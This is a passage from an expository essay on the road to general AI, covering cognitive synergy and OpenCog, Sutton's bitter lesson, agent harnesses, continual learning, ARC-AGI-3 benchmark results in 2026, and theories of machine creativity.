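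The two parts often fail once they are joined. A route made of 20 passages picked at random from the map would include a false one about 18% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because the planner searches for short routes, and a passage that runs through a solid wall is usually a shortcut.

In his 2026 essay *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel suggests a way to locate such faults. A tester replaces either the robot's map or its planner with a perfect one and sees which replacement helps. Here a perfect map would solve the problem, so the tester would conclude that the memory system is at fault. But a designer could also keep the imperfect map and make two changes that only work together: recording on the map how often the robot has used each passage, and making the planner prefer passages used more often.

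Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, proposed a way to measure synergy. He counts a process as stuck when it can find no step that is likely to bring the goal much closer. The synergy between two processes is then roughly the share of situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose each gets stuck in 40 situations out of 100:

| How the failures overlap | Exactly one stuck | Both stuck |
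|---|---|---|
| Always in the same situations | 0 | 40 |
| Independently of each other | 48 | 16 |
| Never in the same situation | 80 | 0 |

This counts opportunities for one process to rescue the other, but a rescue also requires the second process to use the first one's unfinished work. Goertzel conjectures that useful partners are similar enough to translate each other's partial results cheaply, but different enough to fail at different times. For a problem that process A is working on, the detour through process B pays off when:

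cost(translate to B) + cost(solve in B) + cost(translate back) ≪ cost(solve in A)

If A alone would need an hour, but B needs 20 seconds and each of the two translations takes 5 seconds, using B takes only 30 seconds in total. Goertzel presents this idea as a conjecture and admits that his arguments for synergy in his own system are "hand-wavy".

Goertzel and Monroe add that ten processes may have strong synergy even if no five of them do. This makes progress hard to judge, because a half-finished system might perform poorly even if the finished one would work well. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since the designers of a disappointing system can always say that a part is missing. They also can't test every combination, because twenty mechanisms that can each be on or off give more than a million, not counting the settings within each mechanism.

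In the 2026 essay, Goertzel calls tuning dozens of components at once "intractable" and proposes adding them one at a time. In this version of his theory, which is easier to test than the earlier one, he expects a good component to improve many test results before the others are in place, though he still thinks some gains will appear only when several components come together.

### What OpenCog and similar projects achieved

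Goertzel's team tried to build such a system. Its Novamente Cognition Engine followed Webmind, and in 2008 the team released large parts of the engine as OpenCog, an open-source project. OpenCog's parts share the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links that can hold facts, programs and goals. One part draws conclusions using probabilistic logic, another evolves small programs by variation and selection, and a third selects which items get attention. If the logic part gets stuck while extending a pattern, the program-evolving part can try to extend it by its own method.

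Goertzel and colleagues report that Novamente produced research papers and limited practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis. OpenCog then proved hard to scale up and to use. When two developers connected it to neural networks, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural network software. Around 2020, several developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon.

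Hardware had improved enormously by then, but in a way that favoured neural networks over search and symbolic reasoning. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that neural networks run well on graphics chips, which were designed for games and do many calculations at once. Search and symbolic reasoning tend to proceed one step at a time, so they gain less from such chips.

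Other ambitious projects fell short of general intelligence. The General Problem Solver broke goals into smaller goals and solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it couldn't learn. Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, employed people to write down common sense in formal logic and produced a useful database. SOAR, meant as a unified theory of thinking, became a tool for experiments in cognitive science. Pennachin and Goertzel blame the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project on its lack of a theory of mind, and think other researchers were wrong to blame integration itself.

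### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that AI needs a better theory of mind. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of more computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a method that needs ten times as much computing power as a hand-crafted rival will cost what the rival costs now in less than seven years.

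Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go and speech recognition, among other fields. A program using deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

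Deep Blue therefore supports both Sutton and Goertzel. The program itself led to nothing further, as Goertzel says, but its method, large-scale search, was useful elsewhere. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, combined search with neural networks that estimated how promising each position was. Narrow research contributed to more general systems mainly through reusable methods, and much less through finished programs that engineers could combine.

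In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that Sutton overlooked much of the human work. He points out that people designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and that people also choose the network's structure, label its training data and design chips to run it. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity, because the ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. His examples are sound, but moving the work can still greatly reduce it. A designer who builds in one fact about images can reuse it for thousands of kinds of object, whereas a hand-written description of a cat is useful only for cats.

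### One network, many tasks

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 provided a much stronger test of whether a general system needs separately designed parts. At the time, developers usually trained a language model on a large body of text, then trained it again for each task on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how GPT-3 skipped this second stage. A user described the task in ordinary text, perhaps with a few examples, and the model used that text to attempt the task, which is called in-context learning.

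GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 could do unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, an ability GPT-2 mostly lacked. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and fastest when the model received several examples. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks, but not on others such as the reading test SQuAD2.

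One network could do so many tasks because predicting varied text involves many of them. A model has to translate to predict the word after "The French for cheese is", calculate to predict the end of a worked sum, and follow the code to predict the next line of a program. Predicting text is a single, precisely defined task, so in a sense the breadth came from progress on a narrow task, though an unusual one that contains many others.

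Training also does much of the integration. Every prediction error leads to small changes throughout the network, so its parts develop together. If engineers trained the maze robot's map and planner as one network and measured success by whether the robot arrived, each false shortcut would lead to corrections in both. The map might learn to mark doubtful passages in a form the planner could use, without anyone designing that form.

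This is strong evidence against the view that people must work out by hand how the parts of a general system fit together, but weaker evidence against cognitive synergy itself. Different processes inside a trained network may well support one another as Goertzel describes, but training would have produced the arrangement. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still believed that designs centred on language models were too simple to reach human-level AGI, but his newer system, OmegaClaw, puts a language model at its centre and adds Hyperon's memory and reasoning. He hopes such agents can help to build their successors, though he says this has not yet been demonstrated.

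### The parts that engineers still add

AI systems still combine separate modules. AlphaGo had a hand-designed link between its networks and its search, and Bennett expects AGI to be a fusion of several approaches. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes current agents as a model combined with "human-designed harness infrastructure". The harness supplies tools and memory, limits what the agent may do, and checks its work.

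These modules are easier to join than OpenCog's were, because most of them exchange text and code, which the model already handles. But the integration bottleneck can still appear. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that moved old tool results from the model's input into storage and gave the model a command to retrieve them. The storage worked, but the models rarely used the command, and it did not make them more accurate.

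Other parts of the harness became less important as models improved. Fan and colleagues gave models a written plan that they could update as they worked. Weaker models solved more tasks with the plan, while stronger ones solved about as many as they did without it and mainly saved money by doing less unnecessary checking. Models that were good at using a command line could manage without special tools for reading and editing files. The study used three Nemotron-3 models and one from Mistral, so it doesn't show how far this trend has gone in the best models.

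Engineers can also train a model to do what a specialised harness would otherwise make it do. In *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a second agent used guidance from a specialised harness to review each step a small model proposed and correct it where necessary. The researchers then trained the small model on the corrected records and removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness. Average success on spreadsheet, app and chemistry tasks rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with the specialised harness attached. Someone or something still had to work out the guidance first, but the trained model no longer needed a separate module to enforce it.

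### Does scale only widen coverage?

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) makes an argument much like Brooks's, but about large models. He says that to get from narrow to general intelligence, a system must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without people adjusting it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. He thinks scale has very successfully widened the range of tasks systems cover and has partly helped them adapt on their own, but has barely helped them change their structure. People still choose the type of network, the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and often fifty or more other settings.

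Kriuk proposes an index of adaptivity:

α = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) · ρ

Here *h* is the number of settings that people must choose for each new task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a system hand-tuned for that task, and ρ is the new system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned one's. A system that needs 5 settings where the hand-tuned one needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The book is theoretical and does not calculate the index for current agents.

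Current agents meet Kriuk's own definition better than his argument suggests. He allows a system to have fixed settings as long as nobody has to change them for each task, and he accepts in-context learning as adaptation. A language model keeps the same layers and parameters whether the user wants a poem or a repaired program. Kriuk objects that the wording of a request is another setting that a human has to choose. This is fair when users have to try many wordings to get a good result, but a human expert would also need a plain description of the task.

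His example of fixed structure is a large language model facing a problem that a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, would solve better. The model does not turn into a decision tree, but an agent with access to a computer can write a program that builds one, run it on the data and use the answer. The whole system, though not the network itself, then has a structure that suits the problem.

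Kriuk's argument about how people develop these systems is stronger. He says building and running a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow model took in 2016. A leading model also does far more tasks, so the work per task may have fallen. But Kriuk wants to eliminate the human work and doesn't think spreading it over more tasks is enough.

Some of the design work is now automatic. *MemoHarness* (2026) adapts a harness using records of earlier attempts, and describes another system, Meta-Harness, that searches for better harnesses. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) alternates between revising the harness and training the model. Each revised harness changes the experience on which the model trains, and the updated model's behaviour guides the next revision. The Qwen-Planner-Agent experiments cover planning on mobile phones and general tool use, which is too limited a range to show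 that the design of a general system could be automated.

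## Why is it hard to adapt to an unfamiliar situation?

By Kriuk's definition, a general system must adapt to new tasks without people adjusting it. It must pick out the facts that matter, cope when past experience is misleading, and keep what it learns. Researchers faced all these difficulties long before language models existed. Since March 2026, a set of simple video games has tested how well the best models handle some of them.

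### Knowing what to ignore

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, which arises when a program uses formal logic to reason about the effects of its actions. If a robot picks up a cup, the program needs a statement that the cup is now in the robot's hand. It also needs statements that the walls are still the same colour, that the door is still shut and so on, because formal logic has no built-in rule that things stay the same unless an action changes them. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, programmers could need to write nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

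Logicians have since solved this narrow version by giving the program a rule that every fact stays the same unless an action is listed as changing it. This works if somebody can list everything each action changes, which is easy for chess but impossible for an ordinary kitchen.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the battery out on a wagon. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realise that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third robot, told to ignore irrelevant consequences, never enters the room because it is busy listing the thousands of consequences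 it should ignore.

A faster computer wouldn't solve these robots' problem. Suppose a robot knows a million facts and can check one per millisecond. Checking them all would take about 17 minutes. But facts often matter only in combination, like the positions of the battery and the bomb, and checking every pair at that rate would take almost 16 years. AIXI avoids the problem only because it has unlimited time.

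People seem to adapt to unfamiliar situations by never considering most facts, though nobody has been able to write down how they do it. Language models learn something similar from data. For each prediction, the network gives every earlier token in its input a weight that controls the token's influence, and training adjusts how the network sets these weights. Since people mostly write about what matters to them, the model learns a good deal about relevance from the text.

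What a model has learned about relevance can also cause mistakes. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added true but irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis somebody had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, perhaps because the numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost much less accuracy than most. The experiment is too old to be strong evidence about today's best models, but any system that learns from past cases which information to use may use the wrong information in a new one.

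### When past experience misleads

The kiwi problems are a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it is used in. A larger shift can make an accurate rule very inaccurate. Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule based only on the ground is right for 95% of the photographs, while one based on the animal's shape is right for only 93%, because some animals are partly hidden.

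Training favours the rule about the ground, which will also score higher on more photographs from the same collection. But in a region where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, that rule is right only 5% of the time, while the rule about shape is as accurate as before.

Adding photographs from fifty regions with different landscapes helps, unlike adding more from the same collection, because the rule about the ground then makes many mistakes during training. Varied training data helps language models in the same way, by leaving fewer situations that are really new. But varied data can't cover every situation, and no designer can prepare a system for every possible shift, because no learner does well on every conceivable problem.

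A system that knows what causes what should cope better with conditions it hasn't seen, because it can work out what will happen under them. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved roughly the converse, that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes in conditions must have learned an approximate model of the causes at work. In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take many steps, must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They also showed that an observer can recover those predictions from the agent's choices.

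The proof uses a bet. Suppose a lever pays out 70% of the time, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must commit to getting either at most *r* payouts or more than *r*. If *r* is 50, a competent agent chooses "more", and if *r* is 90, it chooses "at most". A perfect agent switches at exactly 70, so an observer who tries every value of *r* learns the payout rate without looking inside the agent.

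The method works even with a poor agent. One that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent would still have to switch between 68 and 72. With 10,000 pulls, it would have to switch between about 6,980 and 7,020, so we could infer the payout rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state in full and get from any state to any other. The agent must also do reasonably well on every goal up to a certain length, including odd ones like the bet. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can pick the better of two levers by knowing which one gives a reward more often, without knowing how often either does.

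Few real situations meet all these assumptions. The theorem is also about new goals in a familiar world, so it doesn't explain how an agent could quickly learn a model of an unfamiliar one. But it counts against the idea that a system could become general by collecting useful habits without learning how its world works.

### Learning without forgetting

An agent that meets something new should learn from it permanently, but neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they acquire new knowledge. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and even a model whose output is a single weight *w* can show it. Task A requires an output of 1, task B requires −1, and the error is the square of the difference between the actual and required outputs. Each training step moves *w* halfway to the value that the current task requires.

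Suppose the model has learned task A perfectly, so *w* is 1, and now trains only on task B:

| Training steps on B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.998 |
| Error on B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Error on A | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.99 |

The training procedure doesn't preserve performance on task A, because the error on A no longer affects the weight. Mixing the two tasks doesn't help here either, because the best compromise, *w* = 0, gives an error of 1 on both.

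The model can learn both tasks if it has a second weight and a signal *c* that is 1 during task A and −1 during task B. Its output is now *w*₁ + *w*₂*c*. Starting from zero, training on A raises both weights to 0.5, which gives the correct output of 1. Training on B then lowers *w*₁ to 0 and raises *w*₂ to 1, which gives the correct output of −1. These two changes cancel out on task A, so the model's output there is still 1.

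Real tasks usually share some of a network's weights, so learning one tends to disturb others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add 1 to single digits, then quickly lost that ability as it learned to add 2.

One way to preserve old knowledge is to keep mixing old examples into the training data, but this requires storing the examples and doing extra training. Another is to penalise changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. In the one-weight model, a penalty strong enough to protect task A would stop the model from learning task B. Protecting old knowledge can therefore make a network less able to learn new tasks.

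Even without any such protection, networks can lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. They measured only how well the network learned the current task, so forgetting earlier ones didn't count against it. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would score 50%. This was about the accuracy of a simple model with no hidden layers. The team found the same decline in a simulated walking robot when they kept changing how slippery the ground was.

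A network can lose its ability to learn partly because some of its units come to output zero for every input. These units get no correction from training, so they stay that way. Dohare and colleagues prevented this decline by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values. Their method isn't designed to help the network remember what it has already learned.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to achieve both. Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, and for each new fact they updated only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with ordinary retraining, but its score on questions about older knowledge fell by only 11% instead of 89%. Like the second weight in the example, this method keeps new learning away from what the model already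 knows.

Google researchers proposed a network called Hope in late 2025, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a method in which one copy of a model, given a worked example, corrects a second copy that doesn't have the example. The second copy trains on its own attempts, so its parameters change less than they would if it imitated somebody else's answers. The model learned several skills in a row with much less forgetting than usual.

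These experiments used fairly small models and short series of tasks, so they don't show that a leading model could learn safely for years. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) found that most systems still keep their memory outside the model, and that retraining a model or editing its knowledge still risks catastrophic forgetting.

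### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, the AIXI approximation that played perfect three-card poker was not very intelligent, because it needed five million rounds to learn.

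Chollet published the definition alongside a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are all different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

By 2026 models were scoring well on both, but the scores had become hard to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the correct colours while solving a puzzle, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It also thinks developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them, so that few puzzles in the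 real test would be new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

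The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition.

To check that the games were fair, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the final set only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

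The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level it is roughly:

(*h*/*a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI used. If people typically need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% for the level. One that needs 100 would score 1%, but the testers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline, so the lowest score for finishing a level is about 4%. An AI can earn a little extra credit on a level by beating the baseline, but this can't make up for levels it never finishes.

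Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later changed it to roughly the median of those who finished the level, which is an easier standard but still excludes players who didn't finish.

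The scoring counts only actions in the game, so it penalises blind trial and error but not slow or compute-intensive reasoning between moves.

### How the models failed at first

In spring 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts to find out why. The most common failure was to learn what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. Both observations were correct, but the model didn't understand how they fit into the game, and it never planned to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

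Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Past experience was harmful here, like the rule about grass and sand.

Solving a level could also leave a model with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. This was wrong, but the level was easy enough to solve anyway. The model kept the same assumption on the next level, where it didn't work, and never recovered.

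The harness was part of the problem. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8%, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game takes up 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 42 pictures.

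OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but the changes only let the model remember what it had seen and thought, as every human tester could, and gave it no information about the games.

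### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2% a few days earlier. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model turned some of the games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections. The size of its lead over OpenAI's model is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an outdated connection that lacked useful features.

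In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation now uses two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the developer's own software condenses the record when it gets too long.

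Later scores also depend on the harness. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November but doesn't name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. The published 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 must also come from the adapter, because Faisal reports a standard score of 81.2%.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
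|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

So models from three companies have roughly matched the human baseline when they can keep their reasoning, but none has yet done so with notes alone. Progress has been fast in both cases. The best standard score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months.

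### What Astra remembered and what it built

The standard harness brings back a form of the frame problem. A model has to decide what to write down before it knows which facts will matter later, and it loses whatever it leaves out. With this harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no extra reasoning. Astra needed much less reasoning on each move once it could build on its earlier reasoning.

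The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had made similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks earlier, and it scored only 38.3%, though on the public games. Memory was necessary for a near-perfect score, but the newer model also used it much better.

The adapter is also very different from a harness that people design for particular games. When researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a more general harness, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it. This harness reached 99% on the public games in July with models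 older than Astra. But the researchers had supplied the crucial idea of building and testing an explicit model of the game world.

Astra did much of this without being given the method. In its notes it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote software for a maze with guards, starting with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for fights and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This took Astra from noticing effects to having a model that predicts them, a step that Opus 4.7 had missed in the spring.

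Astra also learned with little experience. With the adapter and the most reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could solve the games.

Whether this makes Astra as efficient as people in Chollet's sense depends on what one counts. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. The bigger difference is in earlier experience. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Chollet's definition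 accounts for this experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score covers only what happens after the game begins.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation keeps the test games hidden, but it accepts that practice on imitations could raise scores without improving anything else. A model trained this way would still have to work out the rules of each new game, but the general format would be familiar.

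### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says that Astra has met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Every game in the benchmark has fixed rules, no randomness and a definite goal, which the player has to discover. Somebody who starts a company or raises a child has to decide what to aim for, and may change their mind along the way.

The games also don't test learning that lasts. A model can carry what it learns from one level to the next, but its parameters stay the same throughout, and its notes are for that game only. Some harnesses go a little further. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its own stored skills as it plays. It scored 20.5% on the public games for $774, while a comparable agent with the same model scored 8.3% for $5,674. These skills are still text and code outside the model, so learning them doesn't change the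 network and can't cause catastrophic forgetting.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning first among the gaps in current AI. According to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, he said that most models are effectively frozen after training, can't plan over years, and are inconsistent, solving olympiad problems but making simple mistakes when somebody rephrases a question.

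The first gap remains. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a frozen model can learn a great deal within one task if its harness preserves its reasoning, so the gap is less serious than it seemed in February. But current agents are in much the same position as a new employee who has to reread all their notes every morning, and who would be at a disadvantage after a year.

There is little evidence on planning over years. Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering projects for days, which is a big advance but a long way from years. Such planning is also hard to test while developers replace their models so often. Fable 5.2 appeared only ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

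Consistency has improved, at least in the games. GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% across six settings, which leaves little room for careless mistakes. But it loses about 30 points when it has to rely on its notes, so its performance still depends heavily on how it receives information. A person's performance would too, but people seldom forget their reasoning after every move.

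Adaptation may now be weakest in the physical world, which was not among the three gaps that NDTV reported. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. The figure dates from earlier in the year, so newer robots may do better. A kitchen is harder than an ARC-AGI-3 game in several ways. In the game, nothing changes while the model thinks, and the model can see the whole screen and often undo a move. A robot has to act on partial and noisy information while things keep moving, and it can't undo a mistake such as breaking a glass. Developers also have far fewer records of people handling objects than of people writing, so a robot meets more situations that its training has not prepared it for.

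## Can machines have new ideas, or only recombine old ones?

People designed every game in ARC-AGI-3, so a player only has to discover existing rules and goals. Goertzel's 2007 remark was about systems that also adapt creatively, and creative people sometimes invent things nobody has designed before. Sceptics have long doubted that a machine could do the same.

### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

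In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea need only be new to whoever has it, so someone who independently thinks of a theorem from 1850 has been creative.

Boden says people produce new ideas in three ways. Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Shakespeare's Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a frayed sleeve. Exploratory creativity produces something new within the rules of a style or theory, such as a fugue nobody has written before. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. For example, the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the rule that organic molecules are always open strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

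In 2009, Boden considered combining ideas the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. A program can easily generate combinations, but 10,000 ideas make about 50 million pairs, and picking out the interesting ones takes the knowledge an adult builds up over a lifetime. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, so this obstacle is much smaller now.

Exploration was easier, if programmers could write down the rules. A family of programs named BACON worked out Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from the data that scientists had used centuries earlier. Critics objected that the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Galileo and his successors first had to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all.

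A program that changes the rules needs a way to propose changes and a way to recognise good ones. Proposing them is easy. Karl Sims's 1991 art program altered its own image-making code at random, sometimes by putting one whole program inside another, and the results often looked nothing like earlier images. But Sims didn't know which visual qualities to favour, so he couldn't program a test for them. A person had to choose the best images from each batch of 12.

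A chess programmer can list the legal moves and define a win. Sims could do neither, because nobody can list the possibilities allowed by rules that don't exist yet, and the old standard of success may not suit the new ideas. People also struggle to judge new ideas. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that washing their hands could prevent deadly infections in new mothers.

The boundary between exploring within a set of rules and changing them isn't sharp. If a style consists of a fixed list of yes-or-no rules, changing a rule is also exploration, within the larger space of possible styles. A computer can search that space if somebody has described it, but nobody has described the space of all possible scientific theories.

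### Does creativity need a philosophical breakthrough?

In a shortened essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years. He is sure AGI is possible, because the laws of physics imply that a computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks researchers have misunderstood what brains do.

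Deutsch thought that people are set apart by their ability to create explanations. They do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper described science. For instance, nobody could have learned that apples fall because space-time is curved just by watching apples. Deutsch thought it futile to treat an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and compared this to trying to cure infections by balancing the body's humours.

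The full essay, *Creative blocks*, adds that nobody can specify the ability to invent new explanations the way programmers specify everything else a program does. An ordinary specification states the correct output for each input, so to write one for this ability, somebody would already need to have the new explanations.

Deutsch concluded that building AGI is a problem for philosophy, not computer science, but he thought a single idea might solve it. He reasoned that apes lack the human ability to create explanations, so the few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees must contain what makes it possible.

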